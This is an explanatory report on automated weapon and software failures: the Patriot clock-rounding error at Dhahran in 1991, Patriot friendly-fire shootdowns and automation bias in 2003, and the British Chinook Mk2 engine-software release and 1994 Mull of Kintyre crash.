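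The last of those 23 digits is worth 1/8,388,608. One tenth is 838,860.8 of these units, and the computer stored 838,860. The missing 0.8 of a unit is about 0.000000095, so the computed time fell behind by that many seconds with every count. In 100 hours the clock counted 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths, and the error grew to:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

This alone does not explain the failure, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are late by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other nearly cancels the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would move the gate by about two millimeters.

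Skeel inquired further and learned that programmers adapting Patriot to ballistic missiles had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but had not inserted it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where it was needed. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. The flaw had been in the code for some 20 years and became dangerous when the programmers only partly improved the time conversion.

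The task did not require the system to count time from when it was switched on. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, reports a colleague's suggestion that the time since the start of the current radar scan would have worked as well. A clock that restarted with each scan could not have built up a large error.

GAO's table puts the gate 687 meters off target after 100 hours, while other accounts put it just over half a kilometer off. The figures differ because they use different speeds for the Scud. GAO's table implies about 2,000 meters per second (687 meters divided by the clock error of 0.3433 seconds), close to the Mach 6 that *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war, gives for a falling Scud. But GAO's text gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 meters per second. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a short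 account of the arithmetic, uses that lower figure, as does a recalculated table from Florida State University.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift at 2,000 m/s (meters) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

At either speed, the target was hundreds of meters outside the gate after 100 hours. Program officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which puts the target at the gate's edge. A shift of 55 meters was 20 percent, so the gate must have been about 275 meters across. The target left it after about 20 hours at the higher speed and about 24 hours at the lower.

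### From the Israeli data to the strike

Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders had portable recorders but did not use them because they feared one might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used portable recorders on their own Patriots and passed the results to the US Army.

- **February 11:** The program office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift in the range gate after eight hours of continuous running.
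- **February 16:** The office released software that corrected the time calculation.
- **February 21:** The office sent Patriot users a message. It said that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way.
- **February 25:** At 8:32 p.m. a Scud hit the barracks. Alpha Battery, which was guarding Dhahran Air Base, had been running for more than 100 hours and did not engage it.
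- **February 26:** The corrected software arrived in Dhahran.

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an earlier account based on Army papers that the Associated Press obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, differs from GAO's on two points. It reported that the technicians sent no alert to crews in the field, and that the new software tape reached Saudi Arabia on February 24. GAO had several more months and interviewed the program office, so its description of the February 21 message is probably right. In both accounts, nobody told the crews to restart their computers. The two arrival dates are compatible if the tape reached Saudi Arabia on the 24th and Dhahran two days later. Army officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange wartime air and ground transport.

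Alpha Battery's computer had been running for at least 100 hours when the Scud struck, so the battery must have last started it no later than the afternoon of February 21, the day of the message. The computer had passed the 20-hour mark by about midday on February 22. The battery then guarded the air base for more than three days without being able to track a Scud reliably.

The crew had little chance to notice the clock error. According to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, Iraq fired no Scuds at Dhahran between January 26 and February 23. Two came on the 23rd, but one was on a harmless path and the other broke up in flight.

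On the evening of the 25th, Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the Patriot battalion, watched on a monitor in an underground bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base. He could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. The warhead hit a warehouse that the Army was using as a barracks in the suburb of Al Khobar. Most of the soldiers inside had just arrived. About 100 were wounded, and 13 of the dead came from one Army Reserve water-purification unit, the 14th Quartermaster Detachment, as Kozaryn (2001) recalled in *Scud Alert*.

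Officials at a press briefing initially pointed to the location of the barracks and the path of debris from a disintegrating Scud, and a senior officer said the missile had been tumbling. Army investigators later concluded that the exact cause could never be known for certain, but that the software fault was the most likely one. The Army's public statement in June did not mention that briefly shutting down the computer might have prevented the failure. This became public in August, when the documents were released.

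### What the program office believed about the crews

Army officials told GAO they had thought the Israeli experience was atypical. They assumed other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

After the warning, the office checked the data and changed the software, but it treated the fault as minor. The technicians considered the change less important than other improvements they were working on, and a program office report said "no significance was given this change" because nobody had seen related tracking problems before. The lack of earlier sightings was weak evidence that the problem was absent, because few Scuds arrived at Dhahran and American batteries had no recorders.

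Officials also never used the Israeli data to work out when Patriot would stop tracking. If the gate shifts by 20 percent in eight hours and fails at 50 percent, it fails after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Knowing this would have made it much more important to check the assumption about the crews, which the office could have done by asking the battalions how long their computers had been on.

The assumption had some basis. Crews usually shut the computers off briefly after several hours, according to the Army papers. Because satellites warned of Scud launches, commanders also did not have to keep every radar and launcher at full alert around the clock. But the batteries were guarding fixed sites against missiles that could come at any hour, so some crews were likely to leave the computer on.

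*Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors, and argues that the Army could not have prevented it by improving its organizational culture and structure. The disconnect was real, but the second claim is doubtful, because the message of February 21 came from the Army's own program office, which could have specified how many hours of running time were too long. The Army also modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so slow software development was not the problem.

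### The case for the office

Patriot was used in a kind of war it was not built for, with equipment that was barely ready. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, there were only three PAC-2 missiles, the version meant for use against ballistic missiles. All three were being used for testing, and they went to Saudi Arabia with "experimental" still stenciled on their sides. Nobody had used Patriot against Scuds, so the Army learned how Scuds behaved largely by observing each launch. The programmers were modifying old assembly code, written instruction by instruction for one type of machine, on a computer of 1970s design.

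They also had more visible problems to solve. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and the missiles often broke apart on the way down, so five could look like fifteen on radar. One of the wartime software versions was meant to help crews identify the real targets. By comparison, a drift of 55 meters after eight hours, with the target still inside the gate, could reasonably have seemed minor. Installing each new version also took a battery out of action for at least one to two hours, which was a reason not to rush out every small correction.

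The US State Department's inspector general reportedly took a harsher view. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Says Action on Israeli Warnings Could Have Averted Deaths from Scuds* cites an Israeli newspaper's summary of his finding that the military might have prevented the deaths by acting sooner on Israel's warning. This criticism is hard on the programmers, who took five days, but fairer when applied to the ten days between the software's release and its arrival.

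The clock error prevented the battery from attempting an intercept, but it is also uncertain whether a working battery would have saved the barracks. The Army credited Patriot with shooting down nearly every Scud it faced, but *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) identified many examples in news footage of Patriots missing their targets, and a few of Patriots hitting a Scud without destroying its warhead. The Dhahran Scud broke up as it fell, which would probably have made it harder to hit.

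### A threshold and an action

A crew that read the message of February 21 could not tell whether its own run was "very long", and the only remedy on offer was software that had not arrived. A usable warning needed a threshold, so that crews knew whether it applied to them, and an action they could take at once. It might have read:

> Restart the weapons control computer at least every eight hours until you have installed the new software. After about 20 hours of continuous running, the radar will not track Scuds. A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds, so arrange cover from another battery first.

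The office had everything in those five sentences, or could have calculated it, within days of receiving the Israeli data. Restarting set the clock back to zero and removed the accumulated error. The eight-hour limit leaves a wide margin, because the Israeli data had shown the target still inside the gate after eight hours. The corrected software had to travel by air and road, but this instruction could have gone out in the message that the office sent anyway.

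Restarting carried a small risk. Three restarts a day would have left a battery blind for at most four and a half minutes. A Scud's flight lasted about seven minutes, and a satellite warning left the battery only the last minute or two, so a badly timed restart could have let one through. On February 16 a Scud fell into the harbor at Al Jubayl, about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier, while the local Patriot battery was down for maintenance. Neighboring batteries could not always provide cover. On the night of the Dhahran strike, the only other battery in range was out of service. Still, these short, planned outages were a much smaller risk than three days of blindness that nobody knew about.

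The crews might also have learned of a specific limit on continuous running much earlier, from the system's specification and manuals. Ladkin notes that GAO never says whether Patriot's written requirements set such a limit. If they had set one, testers could have run the computer up to the limit and seen how far the gate moved. After the war, the program office ran an endurance test to check that long runs caused no other problems.

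## Patriot friendly fire and the human-factors warnings, 1985 to 2007

At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at a real missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on two allied aircraft misidentified as missiles, killing three airmen. An American pilot also fired on a Patriot radar, apparently believing it was about to shoot. The Army already knew from operational tests that Patriot could misclassify targets, and from exercises that too few friendly aircraft could be identified electronically. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who had tested an early Patriot control panel, had warned in 1992 against relying on the system's automatic mode.

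### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's computer sorts its radar tracks by type, including aircraft, tactical ballistic missiles (such as the Scud) and anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself. It classifies a track mainly by how it flies, including its speed, altitude and angle of descent, and by whether it answers an identification signal. The classification appears as a symbol on the screens of two soldiers, an officer and an assistant, who sit side by side in a truck-mounted control station. A coordination center at battalion headquarters directs several batteries.

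Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the next step depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until a soldier authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a soldier stops it. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. There would have been few friendly objects at that altitude for Safeguard to misidentify. Patriot operates lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

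Identification friend or foe (IFF), the system of radio queries and coded replies that misled the crew of the *Vincennes*, exists to protect friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply identifies an aircraft as friendly. An aircraft that does not reply may still be friendly, because its transponder may have failed, the battery may not have the current codes, or too many radars may be querying the aircraft at once. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, such overloads had jammed transponders in earlier tests and exercises. Missiles never reply to IFF queries, so an aircraft with a dead transponder lacks the clearest sign that it is not a missile.

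### The Tornado, March 22

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at 23:48 GMT on March 22, 2003, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly. Some accounts give the date as March 23, which it already was in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

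The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They interrogated the track, got no reply and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. The track was the Tornado starting its descent. Its flight path fitted Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

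Several checks that might have saved the aircraft failed together. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Mode 4 had worked when ground crew tested it before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. Mode 1 might have served as a backup, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes.

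The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew that knew the two jets were flying together would have been more likely to recognize both as friendly.

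American and British officials emphasized different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, said a transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament there was no single cause and listed Patriot's broad criteria and its rules of engagement alongside the transponder. If the British explanation is right, better transponders would not be enough, because some will always fail, and under the 2003 criteria an aircraft with a failed transponder could look like a missile as it came in to land.

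Published figures for how long the crew had to decide range from under ten seconds to three minutes, partly because they measure different things. The Cove's three minutes run from when Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile to when the aircraft was destroyed, so they include the interceptor's flight. The RAF board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds but does not say what starting point he used. He may have meant the last step before firing. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify a target and another 20 to prepare the missile, which is closer to the RAF board's figure than to Hawley's.

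The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so one minute is probably the best estimate. The difference matters because the board also thought that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited a little if they had a minute, but not if they had only ten seconds.

### The F-16, March 24

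Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the radar, but nobody was hurt. Government Executive reported that the Patriot crew had taken cover and left the system to run automatically, and that the system had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of DOT&E, said the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking the aircraft but may have thought it was Iraqi. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing. He also asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war.

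### The F/A-18, April 2

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units tried to add a second check before firing. They left their computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Two Patriot batteries told the coordination center they had detected an Iraqi missile, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News report on Central Command's investigation. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) cited sources who said the screens showed the missile heading for Echo Battery, one of the two batteries. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had traveled with Echo Battery but left before that night.

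The officer directing the battle from the center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer wanted the batteries only to prepare. But the officer either did not know or had forgotten that they were still in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Two interceptors destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

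The soldiers could have called up flight data showing whether the target was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 changed to a missile on Alpha Battery's screens. Riggs's sources said that officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the data, and that the jet returned safely.

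An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order, because he had not ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby arrangement was also partly to blame, because it had turned an order to get ready into an order to fire.

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This protected pilots, but approval might well have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Hawley writes, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

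### Ghost tracks

Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks since before the invasion. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes Riggs's finding that these "ghost" tracks had appeared hundreds of times, and that crews had only malfunctioning cell phones to ask other batteries whether a target was real.

At the battalion's headquarters in Kuwait, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, the prime contractor, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. One officer wrote daily reports on the false tracks and said the reports went to higher command. The battalion's commander angrily demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for crews to practice with. Riggs saw no change in the rules about when to fire.

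A battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, also found that Patriot units in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had not shared what they knew about such anomalies. Riggs reported that pilots did not know about the anomalies either.

Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed Patriot's success in 1991, suggested a cause. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed that when two similar radars in the same mode track one aircraft, one of them may pick up the echo of the other's pulse. It would then put a target at the wrong distance:

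error in distance = (c × difference in pulse times + difference in path length) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. If the two pulses leave one ten-thousandth of a second apart and the paths are equally long, the ghost appears 15 kilometers from the real aircraft. If the timing between the radars drifts, the ghost moves, perhaps as fast as a missile. About 60 Patriot units were in the theater, so many similar radars could interfere with one another.

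Hawley, too, attributes the false track on April 2 to electromagnetic interference. He believes that the interceptor flew toward a missile that was not there, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. The summary of Central Command's investigation reported that the batteries had misidentified the aircraft but did not explain why. Postol's idea could reconcile the two accounts, because in his version the ghosts come from echoes off a real aircraft, but it is still a guess, as his title says. Investigators could not easily settle the matter because none of the battalion's data recorders were working. American Patriot units had also lacked recordings in 1991.

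### Two of 11, or three of 12

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were friendly fire. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) repeats the television program *60 Minutes*' count of three friendly targets in 12 uses, or 25 percent. The extra case is evidently the F-16. Since that Patriot never fired, two of 11 is the better figure for engagements. A count of dangerous misidentifications should include the F-16, but also the near misses that Riggs described.

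Neither percentage measures how often Patriot misidentified an aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. But Patriot had only nine real missiles to engage, so two errors were enough to make almost a fifth of its targets friendly. With 200 real missiles and the same two errors, the share would have been about 1 percent. The board thought Patriot's automatic procedures, which suited a heavy missile attack, were a poor match for a war with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

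The board still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews expected chemical warheads, so holding fire also carried a serious risk.

### What the Army knew before 2003

Hawley had worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army first fielded it in January 1984. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal operating mode. The studies suggested that the automatic mode's logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army heeded this early warning, and its first guidance to units was not to use automatic mode.

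Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. Patriot crews therefore used automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, and almost at once the system fired at targets that did not exist. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts 20 detections of false targets in the first week of the air war. Batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at them. Signals from American radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars had leaked into the open backs of the Patriot radars, and flawed software treated them as targets. The Army changed the software, fitted makeshift shrouds to the radars and had units switch to a manual mode. The Pentagon's researchers found no engagements of false targets after January 23.

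Twelve years before White's death, the Army had seen stray American signals cause Patriot to fire in automatic mode, and had put soldiers back in charge of the decision to fire. According to Hawley, it still ended the war complacent about Patriot and ready to rely on the automatic mode.

In 1992, while working for the air defense community at Fort Bliss in Texas, Hawley argued for caution in several conversations with the people who developed Patriot and its training. He also wrote a paper applying existing research on automation to air defense. He "got nowhere", his project ended, and the paper went unpublished. After the 2003 shootdowns, he gave it to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

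Hawley is the source for both the warning and the compliment, and the Army Research Laboratory published a version of the paper only in 2005. He also concedes that specialists like him are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when or how often. Before changing how every battery operated, a manager in 1992 could reasonably have asked how many aircraft Patriot would shoot down, and Hawley could not have answered.

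The Army's own tests are better evidence that it knew. Hawley's 2007 report describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the test findings did not reach training or operating procedures. Testers assumed that soldiers would catch the errors but never checked whether they could.

The weakness of IFF was at least as well known. Coyle said that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems when air-defense systems tried to tell friend from foe. According to an Army briefing after the invasion, the share of aircraft positively identified in past tests and exercises in the region "remains too low". The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board wrote that it "remains puzzled as to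 why this deficiency never garners enough resolve and support" for a robust fix.

Coyle's explanation, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, was that the Pentagon had not given IFF systems the importance it gave expensive, highly visible acquisition programs. IFF also needs working equipment on both the aircraft and the battery, which often belong to different services. A Patriot program manager could improve the battery's equipment but could not repair the transponder in a Navy fighter or a British Tornado.

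### Twenty years of human-factors records

In 2006, while testing new Patriot software, Hawley's team discussed the early results with the officer who represented Patriot's users in the Army's training command. The officer asked how specialists had missed all this in more than 20 years of human-factors work on Patriot. The team reviewed the assessments and test reports written since the mid-1980s, when the Army set up MANPRINT, its program for human-systems integration.

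The early assessments dealt with controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. That was adequate for a system that soldiers operated mostly by hand. As Patriot became more automated, the soldiers' job became supervising it and stepping in when it was wrong, but the assessments did not change to match. They also did not mention the *Vincennes* or the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, although specialists had discussed both widely.

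Hawley found that many of the problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier test results. The usual response was to dismiss them as isolated training issues that schools or units could fix later, and most of those were never fixed. He also criticizes his own profession, writing that "the MANPRINT community did not raise a red flag". The prime contractor, the Army's developers and its testers also overlooked or played down the problems.

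But Hawley also writes that the reports never discussed the central issues, which were the soldiers' loss of effective control and their need for much greater expertise. Testers most likely recorded individual mistakes without concluding that the job itself had become too hard to do reliably. If so, an official who read the file would have seen signs of the problem but no clear warning about it.

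Calling a fault a training issue also meant that nobody was accountable for fixing it. When equipment failed a test, Army rules required the program manager to write a "get well" plan before the equipment was released to units, and an independent evaluator tracked the repairs. Training problems went instead to the commands that ran the Army's schools and combat units. The evaluator could tell those commands about a problem, but they did not have to acknowledge it, and the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan.

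### General Vane's question

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked in an email how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Official boards had already examined the shootdowns in detail, but Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. That summer and fall, Hawley's team read the boards' reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

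The team reported to Vane in October 2004. It found that Patriot's designers had automated functions without working out what soldiers would still have to do, or whether they could do it. It also found that crews showed automation bias, a tendency to accept the machine's output without checking it. The Army had encouraged this tendency. Patriot's culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", training consisted largely of drills, and inexperienced people often held key positions. An Army board had already concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

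Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the work so that soldiers, not the automated system, made the final decision to fire, and that it develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control and for training that included confusing situations and surprises.

The Army's public account was more favorable. Its December 2004 press release, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, stressed that Patriot had intercepted all nine missiles it engaged. The release expressed regret for the three deaths and listed improvements, including satellite radios for battalion coordination centers and software that was better at classifying and identifying objects. It also said that Patriot soldiers received "extensive training", but did not mention the board's criticism.

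### The PDB-6 test

The Army put many of its technical fixes into Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a new version of Patriot's software. Vane's successor, Robert Lennox, continued Hawley's project, and the team evaluated human performance in PDB-6's operational test. The test also included a trial of a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. Army officials had come to accept that two people in a van could no longer make these decisions alone.

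Between the fall of 2005 and the summer of 2006, Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required level of performance. Testers then scripted events to work around the soldiers' weaknesses. Even so, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were "all-too-frequent".

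Those results do not show that the new software had failed, because the soldiers were poorly prepared and nobody could tell how many of the errors came from PDB-6 and how many from the people using it. Hawley made this criticism himself. The Army Evaluation Center found that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for, a finding that did not depend on separating the two sources of error.

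Hawley describes "enormous pressure" on his team to support a conditional release, which would give units the software on the promise of later fixes. The release request contained what he calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly omitted the problems with training and human performance. The Army had commissioned a study of why its crews shot down friendly aircraft, accepted many of the findings, and run a test in which similar errors recurred. An official relying on the request could have approved the release without learning most of this.

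This account comes from someone whose advice the release request had ignored, but a later official finding supports its main point. In another article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley quotes the head of DOT&E, who also concluded, from a more recent Patriot test, that the system needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

### What improved, and what had not by 2017

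The clearest improvement was a control called Weapon Safe. When an operator selects it, Patriot cannot engage a track until a soldier explicitly consents. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby and removed the hazard that killed White, because readying a launcher no longer fires it.

The Army also added more oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. By 2017 training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught soldiers to question Patriot's classification of a track. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. The Air Force still had to approve any Patriot launch.

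British commanders recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF exchange with a control authority after takeoff, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure set off the cockpit warning. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out these recommendations.

Progress on expertise was much slower. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School successfully demonstrated a different kind of training, in which soldiers repeatedly practiced difficult decisions under expert instructors. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method, which the team considered more important than the equipment. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not substantially longer and that the Army still moved people on before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not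 follow the script.

Hawley had become less optimistic about automation but did not want to abolish it. If many missiles arrive at once, soldiers who check every decision may be overwhelmed. He also doubted that training alone could solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right and then correcting it within seconds.

Friendly fire by air defenses has continued, though not necessarily by Patriot. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, recalls that the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024 and that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. He does not name the Kuwaiti weapon, so the second case may or may not have involved Patriot. DOT&E's reports would be the natural place to check whether Patriot crews now meet the standard the system requires, but the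 Pentagon decided in 2026 to stop publishing them.

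## Britain's Chinook software and Ajax vehicle: test staff overruled or unheard, 1993 to 2026

The public record of what happened to testers' warnings is fuller for two British programs than for Patriot. In 1993 the Ministry of Defence released an updated Chinook helicopter to the RAF, although its own test center could not verify the software that controlled the engines. From 2014 to 2021, technical staff and soldiers repeatedly warned about noise and vibration in Ajax, a new armored vehicle. Ajax is included here, though it is not an automated weapon, because official reviews have traced the warnings about it almost email by email.

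### The Chinook's engine software

In the early 1990s Boeing rebuilt the RAF's Chinooks to a new standard, the Mk2. The upgrade added full authority digital engine control (FADEC), a computer system that regulates fuel flow to each of the two engines. FADEC made the Chinook easier to fly and had a backup "lane" in case the main one failed.

Too much fuel can make a helicopter's engines spin its rotors until they break. Computer Weekly's *The Chinook accident in 1989* describes a ground test in which testers disconnected one of an engine's two speed sensors to imitate gunfire damage when the other was already faulty. The engine control software, FADEC, should have held the fuel supply steady, but it added fuel as if the engine had slowed. The rotors reached up to 140 percent of their normal speed, causing millions of pounds of damage. Computer Weekly is not a neutral source, because it has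 long argued that FADEC made the Mk2 unsafe, but it has also published several of the internal documents.

The ministry hired a software company, EDS-Scicon, to review the code. The company read 17.4 percent of the main lane's code and 19 percent of the backup's, and listed 485 anomalies. It sorted them into four categories and put 56 in Category 1, for those it was highly confident were real errors or discrepancies, according to Computer Weekly's *EDS report on 'dangerous' Chinook software published for the first time*. Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash* reports that EDS-Scicon abandoned the assessment about a year before the 1994 crash because it had found so many anomalies.

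A count of anomalies does not show how many could affect an engine in flight. A more specific finding was that the backup lane relied on an undocumented feature of its Intel processor, which an internal document quoted in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) called "positively dangerous". Hawker Siddeley, which had written the software, assured EDS-Scicon that the code behaved correctly. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* reports that EDS-Scicon found some of the supplier's answers adequate but was dissatisfied that they always implied the code needed no changes.

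### How the Mk2 entered service

The ministry's test center at Boscombe Down advised on whether new aircraft were fit for service. When officials drafted the Mk2's release in 1993, it told them it could not support it, as Philip, Forsyth and colleagues (2011), in *The Mull of Kintyre Review*, recount. Among other concerns, its staff could not verify the FADEC software or put a figure on the risk from its unpredictable behavior. They also recommended limits that would reduce the risk:

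- Crews should test the engines' overspeed protection before flying.
- They should land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup lane or behaved strangely.
- The helicopter should weigh no more than 18 tonnes, against a design limit of 24.5, so that it could still land on one engine.
- It should stay out of cloud and fog below 4°C until icing trials were complete.

On November 9, 1993, Sir Donald Spiers, the official who released new aircraft for military use, issued an interim release that made these limits compulsory. The RAF issued its own release shortly afterward.

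Spiers heard the warning but overruled part of it. He had reasons to go ahead, since initial releases with restrictions were common and the old Chinooks also had problems, including poor reliability and inadequate manuals. But the restrictions mainly reduced the consequences of an engine fault. They did not make the software less likely to fail, and the weight limit would have been little help if a fault had affected both engines at once.

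### The crash of June 2, 1994

Boscombe Down stopped its own test flights of the Mk2 on June 1, 1994, because of concerns about FADEC. The next day, Mk2 ZD576 left Northern Ireland for Fort George, near Inverness, with four crew and 25 security and intelligence staff on board. Just before 6 p.m. it hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, in Scotland, in an area of low cloud and fog, killing all 29 people.

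The helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire damaged much of the wreckage. An RAF board of inquiry thought the pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had most probably chosen too shallow a climb to clear the hill, but did not find them negligent. In 1995 two senior officers reviewing the board's report, John Day and William Wratten, found both pilots "negligent to a gross degree". RAF rules allowed that finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever".

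The ministry had some good evidence against the software theory. The civilian investigator found that both engines had been working normally at the time of the crash, and saw no sign of a relevant malfunction, except possibly in the radar altimeter. About 20 seconds before impact, a crew member had changed the navigation system's waypoint by hand, which the ministry took to show that the pilots were in control. But the investigator said he could not verify that the helicopter had been fully serviceable. He later told Lord Philip's review that he would probably have found evidence of any malfunction, but could not be certain.

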